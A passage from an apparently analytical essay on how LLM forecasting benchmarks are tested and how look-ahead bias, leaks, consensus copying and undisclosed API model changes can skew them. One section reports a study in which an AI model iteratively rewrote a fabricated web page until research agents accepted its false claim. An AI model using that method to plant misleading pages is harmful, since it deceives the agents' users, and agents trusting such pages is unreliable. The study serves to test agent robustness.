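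That is true of the top two, but the test was too weak to establish much more. AskNews did better than the bot with no research, but their intervals overlapped, and an experiment that can't clearly separate searching from not searching is unlikely to detect a modest difference between two search services. Three set-ups, two from the search company Exa and one from Google, did so much worse than AskNews that their intervals didn't overlap with its interval. Two 95% intervals that don't overlap are usually stronger evidence of a difference than the conventional 5% threshold requires. With this many set-ups a fluke is possible, but Metaculus may go too far in attributing every difference to noise. All the bots answered the same questions, so comparing their scores question by question would be more sensitive.

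Metaculus also has a longer, more persuasive record from running bots with various providers in three tournaments in 2025. No provider had a statistically significant advantage, and the leader changed from season to season.

Using several providers looks more promising. In a survey of 39 bot makers from the autumn 2025 tournament, the number of research sources correlated with the total score (0.42). Prize winners used 1.75 sources on average, compared with 1.00 for the others. But people who connect more sources probably also put more work into the rest of their bots, so this is weak evidence that the sources helped. In the spring 2026 survey, reported in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, bots that researched parts of a question separately also tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.24 and not significant.

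Search tools differ in what they find. *LiveNewsBench* ran the same models with its own search framework and with the search that each developer sells. OpenAI's search raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16%, while Anthropic's lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42%. A model could look up the answers to those questions, so missing a page led directly to a wrong answer. In forecasting, a missed page usually moves the probability by a few points, and chance variation across a few hundred outcomes can easily hide that. A study that switches search providers halfway therefore changes what its model reads, even if no change shows up in the scores.

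### Who chooses the sources

When a researcher picks the news articles that a model uses to predict returns, a good result could reflect the researcher's choice of articles as much as the model's analysis. Chen and Pu let their model search for its own information, which they say "eliminates this attribution problem entirely".

The argument works for individual articles. Nobody at Peking University chose which reports the model would see about each company that night, and nobody could have done so for about 1,000 companies. But Chen and Pu wrote the prompt, in which they asked for the last closing price and a summary of recent news. If they had asked about company filings or option prices, the model would have read different material and might have produced a different top 20.

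The operator of the chat website decided which search service to use, how many searches to allow and what standing instructions to add. *LiveNewsBench* lists differences in prompting, search budgets and search engines as plausible reasons for its mixed results, but these explanations are speculative because the companies disclose so little. An operator can also change any of these settings during a nine-month study without telling anyone.

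Most of the influence over sources has passed from the researchers to the companies behind the model and its search tool. This is partly an improvement, because those companies have no stake in the study's result. But the portfolio's return still can't be attributed to the model alone, because it comes from the whole system. To measure how much the search tool contributes, a researcher could send the same questions through two different tools on the same night. Giving different models the same pages would be a better way to compare their judgement, though it would no longer test how well they search.

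### False and planted pages

Live search guarantees that a page existed when the model read it, but the page may still be wrong. It may contain honest mistakes, such as those in an early report that a newspaper later corrects, or somebody may have published it to mislead.

In July 2025, the ByteDance team also tested planted pages. It chose five questions about coming events and a very unlikely or impossible answer to each. One of these answers was that the Shanghai Sharks, who don't play in the NBA, would win the 2026 NBA championship. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a realistic page supporting the false answer, and the team put it on a public website. The team then gave four research agents the question, a link to the page, a remark that the user had found breaking news there, and a request to look for more sources. If an agent didn't accept the false answer, Gemini analyzed the agent's response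 to find out why the page had failed, then rewrote the page.

The page misled the agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba in all five cases, although they had also read other sources. Google's agent was never misled and never cited the page. The team suggests that Google may have better data on which websites are trustworthy.

The team supplied the link because a brand-new website was unlikely to appear in search results, so the experiment skipped the step at which many planted pages would fail. The team also made the test harsher by improving the pages until they worked. Three of the four agents gave far too much weight to a false page once they had it, but the results don't show how often a live search would find one.

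Newer models are better at recognising a suspicious website when asked. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test with reconstructed fraud sites, every model pointed out fake signs of trustworthiness, such as invented reviews, on nearly all of the sites, but the models identified how the fraud worked on only a third to a half of the sites. People rarely ask for such an assessment in a forecasting prompt, and a false report about a company's earnings may contain none of these fake signs.

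False pages don't introduce look-ahead bias, because they were already online when the model answered. They usually lower the score, so errors on the web are not in themselves a reason to doubt a good result. Share prices are a partial exception, because investors read the same pages. Suppose a false takeover rumour appears on Monday evening. The share opens 4% higher on Tuesday and gains another 3% by Wednesday's open, and the company denies the story on Wednesday afternoon. A model that relied on the rumour would get credit for predicting the 3% gain, and you could tell only from the stored pages that it had used a false report.

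## Answers and expert forecasts that are already online

A search engine can also return correct information about an outcome before it is announced. This happens often in nowcasting because the period being estimated is usually over or nearly over. When a model estimates March inflation in the US on 5 April, shoppers have already paid every price that will count towards the figure, and only the official calculation and announcement remain.

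Some of what the model finds will be legitimate early signals, such as petrol prices, which anyone could follow daily during March. Researchers want to measure how well the model uses these signals. Occasionally the model will find the official figure itself, because somebody has published it too soon. An outcome can also be public before anyone has officially recorded it. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked bots whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. If a company announces such a filing on a Monday and the question closes on the Wednesday, a bot that answers on the Tuesday can look the answer up. Researchers can fix this by discarding every answer given after the announcement. The early release of an official figure is harder to deal with, because they may never hear of it.

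### Twelve hours early

Metaculus calls forecasting tests "guaranteed leak-proof", since nobody knows the truth when the models answer. For official statistics, that guarantee depends on nobody with early access disclosing the figures.

At 8:20 pm on Thursday 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart of changes in US employment since January 2025. The government was due to publish the December jobs figures at 8:30 the next morning, and their release revealed that the chart already included them, according to CBS News. The chart's figure of 654,000 new private-sector jobs "since January" exactly matched the unpublished data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026). White House economic officials receive the jobs report the afternoon before its release and summarise it for the president. They sign confidentiality agreements,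 and according to Fortune (2026), government policy bars officials from commenting publicly until 30 minutes after the release. The White House called the post inadvertent.

The post appeared during the six months when Zhao and colleagues had models estimate US indicators every hour. Each model would have made about twelve estimates of December job growth between the post and the official release, all within the test's deadline. The chart showed totals since January, so a model would have had to subtract the total through November to get December's figure, and the result would have been approximate because each report also revises earlier months. There is no sign that the models did this. Across all the job-growth releases, they did slightly worse on average than professional economists. But a more obvious leak could have given each model about twelve correct answers without breaking any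 rule. Researchers can guard against this by checking afterwards for early disclosures and counting only the answers made before them.

### Prices that move before the news

Private leaks are harder to spot, but they may show up in prices. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017) examined stock index and Treasury futures (contracts whose prices follow shares and US government bonds) around 30 regular US announcements. Twenty of the announcements moved markets, and nine of those showed substantial informed trading before the official release. Prices began to move in the correct direction about 30 minutes early, and this drift made up about 40% of the total price adjustment on average.

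Drift can come from a leak, but a trader who forecasts unusually well would also move prices in the right direction. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes research that linked such price moves to a forecast made entirely from public information. But there is also evidence that early access matters. In 2017 the UK Statistics Authority stopped giving government officials early access to market-sensitive figures. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, found that the drift before three British announcements, including consumer prices, then weakened. Early access therefore probably explains some of the drift, and good forecasting may explain the rest.

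A model with live search almost certainly could not infer the answer from the drift. Zhao and colleagues estimate that an inflation surprise of typical size moves US stock index futures by about 0.11% in the 35 minutes around the release. Price movements unrelated to the surprise are around 0.19% over the same period, so a drift of this size before a single release would be indistinguishable from them. A leak becomes a serious problem for a nowcasting test when someone posts the number where a search engine can find it.

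### Sixteen indicators, every hour

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, LiveMacroEval, is the most thorough test so far of how models handle outcomes that already partly exist. It covers sixteen indicators in four groups: production, spending and prices, jobs, and housing. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B. Every hour, each model received two prompts that together covered all the indicators, and chose its own searches. The main results cover official releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

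Combining sixteen indicators into one score is awkward. If you add up the squared errors, sales of existing homes account for 45% of the total, simply because the numbers are large. If you divide each error by the usual size of the figure, producer prices dominate instead, because their monthly changes are close to zero. Zhao and colleagues weight each indicator by how strongly share prices have reacted to it in the past. For each release, they turn the model's last estimate into a predicted market move:

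predicted move = β × (x − c) / σ

Here x is the model's estimate and c is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. σ is the standard deviation of past surprises, meaning the differences between the official figure and the consensus. β is the average market move for a surprise of one σ, which they estimated from releases between January 2010 and October 2025. The score then compares the squared errors of the predicted moves, added up over all releases:

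score = (consensus error − model error) / (consensus error + model error)

The consensus never predicts a surprise, so its predicted market move is always zero. A model that does as well as the consensus scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose the consensus for inflation is 3.4%, a model estimates 3.3%, and σ is 0.1 percentage points. The model predicts a surprise of −1 σ, which implies that shares will rise by 0.11%. If they rise by 0.20%, the squared error is 0.20² = 0.040 for the consensus and 0.09² = 0.0081 for the model, and the model scores 0.66 on this release. But if shares fall by 0.20% for an unrelated reason, the model scores −0.41, even if inflation was exactly 3.3%. The score is therefore a noisy measure of the estimates' accuracy.

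GPT-5 scored +0.004, statistically indistinguishable from the consensus. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028, Claude −0.029 and Qwen3-80B −0.122. A simple statistical model that extrapolates each indicator from its own past scored −0.118, so Qwen3-80B, even with search, did no better than a method that uses no news.

GPT-5's tie is fragile. It depends on good results for consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers, which together added 0.018 to its score, while the other fourteen indicators lowered it by about 0.014. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each model's last estimate with its median estimate from the day before the release, GPT-5 fell to −0.017 and Qwen3-235B led with −0.007. In a follow-up on releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026, GPT-5 scored −0.118. Both samples are small, since the follow-up covers one month and the original result covers five or six.

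The models were weakest on inflation and retail sales. Their average score was −0.044, and consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of that shortfall. The models had little room to beat the economists on prices. The economists' consensus forecast for annual consumer price inflation was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure in four of the five months, and their consensus for the Federal Reserve's target index was exactly right four times out of five.

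Zhao and colleagues also simulated betting one dollar every hour on Polymarket, a prediction market, for the February and March figures. On inflation, following the Cleveland Fed's public nowcast would have returned 91.5% and following the Bloomberg consensus 44.2%. The best model, Qwen3-80B, returned 11.2%, while GPT-5 lost 40.2% and Claude lost 72.0%. The models did better on GDP, where all four made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast. On unemployment, Claude came first and the consensus lost every bet. These returns are less precise than they look because hundreds of hourly bets depend on the same few outcomes.

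### What happens after the release

When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 keep estimating three indicators after their release, its estimates moved to the published figures within a day. For example, its estimates for March unemployment went from 4.40–4.45% to the official 4.30%, and those for GDP growth went from 2.1–2.3% to 2.0%.

The score uses only the last estimate before each release, so a wrong clock setting can distort it even if it affects few answers. If the software treats a 9:30 answer as if it came before an 8:30 release, the only answer scored for that release is one the model could have looked up. Repeating this error at every release would make a poor forecaster appear almost perfect.

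Zhao and colleagues' second conclusion is less convincing. They argue that because the search tool finds the official figure so quickly, the errors before the release probably reflect real uncertainty and not a failure to find public information. But a published inflation figure is among the easiest things to find on the web, because every news site repeats it in nearly the same words as the question. The check doesn't test whether the tool can find a useful signal in a weekly fuel report, which is much harder.

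Zhao and colleagues' own data on inflation in March 2026 suggest that the models missed public signals that were not very obscure. The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices. On 5 April, Semafor's *US inflation likely spiked in March, economists predict* (2026) reported that the monthly rise could be the largest since 2022. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which uses daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices, was in the correct range of 2.8% or more at every hour for which they placed a bet on March. Yet from 2 to 7 April, GPT-5's median estimate was 2.5%, and Claude's and Qwen3-80B's were both 2.65%. Only Qwen3-235B, at 3.1%, was close to the official 3.3%. Qwen3-80B's last estimate before the release was still 2.7%.

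GPT-5's estimates jumped from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April, and its last estimate was exactly 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump to two publications that day, a government report on fuel stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting that warned about inflation. The fuel report seems a weak explanation because it added little to what anyone could already learn from March petrol prices. Petrol stocks had fallen by 1.59 million barrels, while analysts had expected a fall of 1.40 million.

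The model may have found a preview of the inflation report. Before the release, the financial news service MNI (2026) published one that gave the Bloomberg consensus as a 1.0% monthly rise. The day before the release, Dismal Science's *Five Indicators to Watch in the March Inflation Report* (2026) gave a consensus of 3.4% for the annual rate. Zhao and colleagues didn't record what the models searched for each hour, so it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

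### Did the models copy the economists?

GPT-5 scored 0.004, and it would have scored exactly 0 if it had copied the Bloomberg consensus every time. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model forecast as well as professional economists or looked up their forecasts.

The previews of the March report show that the models could have looked up the consensus. Zhao and colleagues argue that they couldn't have, because Bloomberg sells it only through its paid terminal. But in the July and August follow-up, they took the consensus from Investing.com, a public website that GPT-5 sometimes cites. Their three direct tests for copying are better evidence than this argument.

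1. They measured the distance between each model's last estimate and the consensus. The median distance was 0.42 σ, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 1 σ. The estimates also didn't move closer to the consensus as the release approached. The median distance was 0.49 σ more than two weeks before the release and 0.41 σ in the last six hours.

2. They checked whether the models changed their estimates of inflation and GDP on the same days, and in the same direction, as the consensus and the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts. Across twenty combinations of model and published forecast, the median size of the correlation was 0.11. Half of the correlations were positive and half negative.

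3. They took GPT-5's largest revisions and checked whether they came within 24 hours of an update to a Federal Reserve nowcast more often than its other revisions did. They didn't, and for two of the three nowcasts they came significantly less often.

Individual forecasts are even clearer evidence against wholesale copying. For retail sales in March, the consensus was a rise of 1.4% and the official figure was 1.7%, but all four models' last estimates were between 0.4% and 0.6%. For the last quarter of 2025, Claude estimated growth of 4.24%, against a consensus of 2.8% and an official figure of 1.4%. Copying the consensus would have been much more accurate in both cases.

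The models could still partly copy expert forecasts. In the prompt, Zhao and colleagues tell the models to search for "expert consensus" and to use "reputable consensus trackers". They ask the models not to copy official sources word for word, but a model that follows these instructions will still take the consensus into account. For instance, it might adjust the consensus or average it with its own estimate.

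The three tests would probably miss a model that averages its own estimate with the consensus. If its own estimate is 0.84 σ from the consensus, the average is 0.42 σ away, the same as the observed median. If the model does this from the start, the distance won't shrink as the release approaches.

The correlation test has a similar weakness, because random variation in a model's answers can hide the influence of the consensus. Suppose the model gives the consensus half the weight, the consensus typically changes by 0.02 percentage points a day, and everything else changes the model's answer by 0.10 points. If the two are unrelated, the expected correlation is

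(0.5 × 0.02) / √((0.5 × 0.02)² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.10

That is close to the 0.11 Zhao and colleagues found. They expected a copying model to show a correlation of 0.8 or more, which is realistic only if the model copies almost everything and adds very little noise. The test of large revisions covers only GPT-5 and the Federal Reserve nowcasts, so it isn't evidence about the consensus.

GPT-5 seems to consult forecasts fairly rarely, judging by the sources it cites when explaining its estimates. Zhao and colleagues collected 7,078 of these explanations from summer 2026, containing 9,430 citations. About 62% of the citations were to official statistical sources, and 5% were to Investing.com or Trading Economics, which publish consensus forecasts. At most about one explanation in fifteen therefore cited either site. GPT-5 may have consulted forecasts more often than this, because news articles also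 mention the consensus and a model may not cite everything it used.

The scoring also favours models that stay close to the consensus. Zhao and colleagues show that a model beats the consensus exactly when

κ < 2φ

where κ is the size of the model's predicted market moves relative to the actual ones, and φ is the correlation between the two. If a model moves all its estimates halfway towards the consensus, κ halves and φ stays the same. With φ = 0.25 and κ = 0.6, a model scores −0.029. Moving halfway to the consensus raises its score to +0.031, although it has learned nothing new about the economy. Partial copying can't rescue a model whose φ is zero or negative, so a score clearly above 0 does require some information that the consensus lacks.

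Something like this may have happened in the follow-up, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 with the usual prompt and +0.020 as a team, in which one agent researched the figures, another checked them and a third combined the results. The team's predicted surprises were about a quarter as large, and it got their direction right 54% of the time instead of 38%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that combining two separate estimates made the predictions more cautious. But the team ran an average of 173 searches each time, so it may also have come across the consensus more often.

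### Why copying matters even without look-ahead bias

A forecast published before the prediction time is legitimate information. If a model reads at 8:00 that a prediction market gives an event a 70% chance, and answers 70%, nothing from after 8:00 has influenced the answer, so the test remains free of look-ahead bias. The forecast may also be very good.

But the result can't show that the model forecasts as well as people do. Paleka and colleagues call such comparisons circular, because a model that copies the crowd will match it even if it has no forecasting ability of its own. They point out that the problem is worse on ForecastBench, where the organisers score open market questions against the crowd's current forecast. A model that finds this forecast can get a nearly perfect score before anyone knows the outcome.

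The distinction also matters to a company that plans to replace its economists with a model, because a model that relies on published forecasts will get worse if people stop making them. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good estimate of tomorrow's inflation figure.

Human forecasters can also see the crowd's forecast before they make their own. Paleka and colleagues reply that humans have an incentive to beat the crowd, and they suggest measuring how much a model improves on it. LiveMacroEval already does this by setting the consensus forecast's score to 0. GPT-5 roughly matched the consensus, so by this measure it added almost nothing to what the economists had published.

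ForecastBench tests models both with and without the crowd's forecast. In results Karger and colleagues presented in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions improved from 0.133 without the crowd's forecast to 0.107 with it. On questions based on data series, which have no crowd forecast, it scored 0.138 both times. The improvement on market questions is what one would expect if the model was using the crowd's forecast, though some of it may be automatic, because the organisers scored open questions against the crowd. Even with the crowd's forecast, the model remained well behind superforecasters, who scored 0.074 on the same market questions.

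The comparison works because the model that wasn't given the market price had no access to news either. With live search, a model can look up the price, so withholding it from the prompt achieves very little. A researcher would have to block prediction markets and every page that quotes them, or give the price to all the models and measure only how much they improve on it.

### Professionals against bots

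Metaculus pays professional forecasters, selected for their record, to answer some of the questions in its bot tournaments, and hides their answers from the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't affect the selection.

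The professionals won by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval for the bots' score from −4.87 to 2.37. They won the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, by 20.03 points, and the interval then was entirely below zero. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit is like giving the correct answer a probability of 41% when the professionals give it 50%. The gap has clearly narrowed, even though the two tournaments used different questions.

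Metaculus rightly warns against calling this result a tie, because the interval also includes a lead of almost five points for the professionals. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but only 21 questions were of the main numeric type and only nine were multiple-choice.

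Individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot by total score. The best bot alone was 4.51 points behind the professional team, while the combined forecasts of two to ten bots were about two points behind. Adding many more bots made the combined forecast worse.

Hiding the professionals' answers prevents bots from copying them directly, but bots can still read other people's forecasts, such as the price of a similar question on a prediction market. Bots that rely heavily on such prices could come close to the professionals but do worse on questions that nobody else has considered. Metaculus could test this by comparing the bots' results on questions with and without a matching public market.

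## Model versions: which model answered and what it already knew

Switching off search stops a model from looking up other people's forecasts, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In a live test, that knowledge can't include the outcome, even if the stated training cutoff is wrong by several months, because the model was trained before the outcome occurred. The cutoff matters if someone later puts the same question to a newer model, which may have been trained after the outcome was known.

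### Late entrants on old questions

Reusing old questions lets benchmark organisers score a new model on the day it comes out, but the model may already have learned the outcomes in training. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) opened 150 prediction-market questions on 14 September 2026 and stored search results about them for two weeks. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the stored results to five models. Four had come out before 14 September, so their weights couldn't contain the outcomes. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, came out after the questions had resolved.

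GPT-6.1 Sol had the best Brier score, 0.208, against 0.217 for the best of the older models. Tao and colleagues left it unranked because they only rank a model on questions that opened after its release.

They also asked GPT-6.1 Sol the questions without the search results. It scored 0.266, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time and similar to the older models' 0.258 to 0.300. They see no sign that it knew the outcomes. That rules out wholesale recall, but a little memory would be hard to detect and could still change the ranking. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe memory as a pull towards the truth. If a model would honestly have answered p, and memory moves it a fraction w of the way to the outcome o, its Brier score improves by

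improvement = (p − o)² · w(2 − w)

With w = 0.1, the score improves by 19%. A score of 0.217 achieved without remembered answers would become 0.176, which matches the prediction markets' score and beats every model's. With w = 0.05, GPT-6.1 Sol's score without search results would have been about 0.295 if it had remembered nothing. That is within the older models' range, so the check would not have detected the remembered answers. There is no evidence that this happened, and the model's lead of 0.009 is small enough to be chance.

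The simplest protection is a deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tested its forecasting agents on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions and excluded every prediction completed after the submission deadline, which removed three models from the results. This rule can be stricter than necessary, because a late run can't leak later information if the model's weights were public before the deadline and it has no search access.

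Average scores are also hard to compare when models join a test at different times, because an earlier model may have been tested during a turbulent period that ended before a later one joined. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for models that extrapolate data series, scores each model only on tasks issued after it joined. It compares two models only on the tasks that both completed, and a new model's rank stays provisional until there are enough shared tasks.

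### Stated cutoff or release date

To test a model safely on old questions, a researcher needs the latest date its training data could cover. The developer's stated cutoff is a poor choice. Paleka and colleagues explain that developers publish it to warn users about outdated answers, and that it may cover only the main stage of training. Later stages, such as training on people's ratings of answers, can add newer information. Some developers, including Mistral, don't always state a cutoff.

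Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responds that it has no information about later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They admit that this could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

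The stated cutoff can also be later than the real one. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that its Federal Reserve documents stop on 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. This kind of error doesn't leak answers, but it spoils any comparison of scores before and after the cutoff.

The release date is safer, because published weights can't contain anything written after their publication. It has to be the exact version's release date, since a provider may update a model and keep its name. Using the release date excludes questions that resolved between the end of training and the release, but Paleka and colleagues note that this gap has been getting shorter.

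A system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation, can give a model information from after its training cutoff. The model behind Anthropic's Claude website had a cutoff of November 2024, but its system prompt reportedly stated that Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025. A researcher who used the website for a backtest on who would be president that February would have given the model the answer, even though the model hadn't learned it in training. An updated prompt does no harm in a live test, because the person who writes it can't know the outcome either.

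### What a changing model can measure

A live test can produce a valid record of predictions without measuring any particular model. Chen and Pu always used the newest model version on a chat website, so their record shows the predictions a user of that website would have got. If the predictions had become worse halfway through, Chen and Pu couldn't have told whether the cause was a new model, a different search tool, an edited system prompt or a market that had become harder to predict.

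Running an unchanging model on the same questions would help show whether a change in score comes from the questions or from the website's system. Suppose the website's Brier score worsens from 0.20 in spring to 0.23 in autumn. If the fixed model's score also worsens, from 0.22 to 0.25, the autumn questions were probably harder. If it stays at 0.22, the website's system has probably changed, though the scores don't show how.

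APIs give researchers more control than a chat website over which model version answers. Many offer both an alias, such as "gpt-4o", and a pinned version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The alias leads to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so the model can change between tests, as it can on the website. A pinned version is much better because it is supposed to stay the same, though researchers have to trust the provider not to change it.

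Researchers who download open weights and run them on their own computers do not have to trust a provider to run the right model. A digital fingerprint of the file can later prove which model answered. But many researchers use open-weight models through a hosting company, and must trust that company to run the right file.

### Changes that nobody announces

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked how far that trust is justified. Before a model chooses a word, it gives every candidate a probability, and some APIs reveal the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of each answer. These values fluctuate a little even if nothing has changed,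 so they compared averages over neighbouring periods of 24 queries:

S = (1/n) Σ |average before − average after|

The sum runs over the n tokens that appeared in either period. They reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a nine-month study would have roughly a 48% chance of at least one change:

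1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.75) ≈ 0.48

This figure is rough, because some endpoints changed repeatedly and the rates differed widely between providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so using an open-weight model gives little protection against changes if another company runs it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

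No changes were found at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but the observations total only 6.9 endpoint-years. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

Only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for detecting model changes from the answers alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

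The team found such prompts by trial and error, recorded 50 answers to each of five prompts and then repeated each prompt three times a day. Three identical answers to one prompt don't show a change, because a prompt with two equally likely answers produces them a quarter of the time. But if nothing has changed, all five prompts should each produce three identical answers on only about one day in a thousand (0.25⁵). The team also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

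In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The hosting company Together AI had listed one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so a script that still used the old name would have received the new model's answers.

A provider can also change a model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one bug also affected the older Claude Opus 3. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their complaints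 from normal variation. A researcher collecting forecasts that month could have received worse answers even though the model's name and weights hadn't changed.

Monitoring is cheap enough to run alongside any study that uses an API. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year with the first method, at GPT-4.1's prices, and $0.52 with the second. If a check finds a change, researchers can separate the results from before and after it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar monitor that uses ordinary questions and a statistical test that researchers can check at any time without causing more false alarms.

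None of these methods shows whether a change matters for forecasting, and a harmless hardware upgrade can trigger an alarm. They also have trouble detecting a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as the randomness setting, then counts the answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. A dishonest provider could still recognise test queries and use the advertised model only for those, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns.

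### Comparing scores on either side of the cutoff

Researchers who can't wait for new outcomes have to estimate how much the model remembers. They usually compare its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, and treat a drop after the cutoff as a sign that it remembered earlier outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie show that this check raises false alarms. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the models should have had no answers to remember. When they split each model's questions into an older and a newer half, four of the five models failed the check because they did better on the older half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast. This is probably because a model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later. The check can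 also miss memorization, since similar scores on older and newer questions don't prove that a model remembers nothing.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate memory from this legitimate advantage, however many questions there are. They propose two ways to add the missing information:

1. Look for a sudden jump in the error at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops there.

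2. Compare the model with a similar one that can't know any of the outcomes. If the first model's error rises by 0.05 after the cutoff and the second's by 0.03 over the same period, the estimated effect of memory is 0.02.

To test these methods, they trained two copies of an Alibaba model on text that included invented news reports about forecasting questions. The text was identical except that only the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. The first copy's Brier score was 0.063 better on questions with 64 reports each, and about 0.01 better on questions with a single report. The jump method dated the leak correctly but estimated its effect at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. It is therefore better for detecting a leak than for correcting scores.

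Among current models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the clearest signal. Zhang and Stadie compared its answers to old questions with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made live for ForecastBench. The jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff was 0.078, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. When they used two other models for the comparison, the jump was 0.034 and not significant.

The test showed no significant jump at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. Superforecasters beat the best model of 2024 by 0.026 on ForecastBench, so the test could easily miss a leak larger than that gap.

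### Asking the model what it remembers

A more direct approach is to ask for the outcome and give the model nothing to reason from. Gao, Jiang and Yan do this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure of recall is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

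recall = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. Average recall was well above zero for the years in the training data but fell almost to zero in 2024, just after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

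Gao and colleagues then had the model rate news headlines and found that its ratings predicted returns better where recall was high. A one-step better rating was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day, and an increase in recall of one standard deviation added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about a third.

In 2024 recall made no significant difference, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation. This is weak confirmation at best, because recall was close to zero for almost every company that year, so there was little variation to test. High recall tends to coincide with heavy press coverage, and dramatic news may be easier to interpret even without memory. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which many providers don't reveal.

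### Models that stop at a given year

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, did this for every year from 1999 to 2024. A model also needs examples of how to follow instructions, and most of those are recent. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 screen public examples and kept about 425,000 that it rated, with full confidence, as free of anything from after 1999.

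As a check, each version had to complete a list of US presidents. None correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. This is weak evidence, because the versions also missed 16 of the 83 answers they could have known.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) trained twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which is safer than using the date printed on the page. They made the instruction examples by having a 2026 model turn old documents into questions and answers, using only words from the document and basic connecting words. This should keep out later facts, although the 2026 model could still produce more questions about topics that became important afterwards.

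Yan and colleagues then had the models rate 61,290 headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a simulated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 3.20. When the model with training data up to 2024 rated all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. The link between ratings and returns also strengthened, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per standard deviation. Hindsight seems to have inflated the results by about 14 to 17%.

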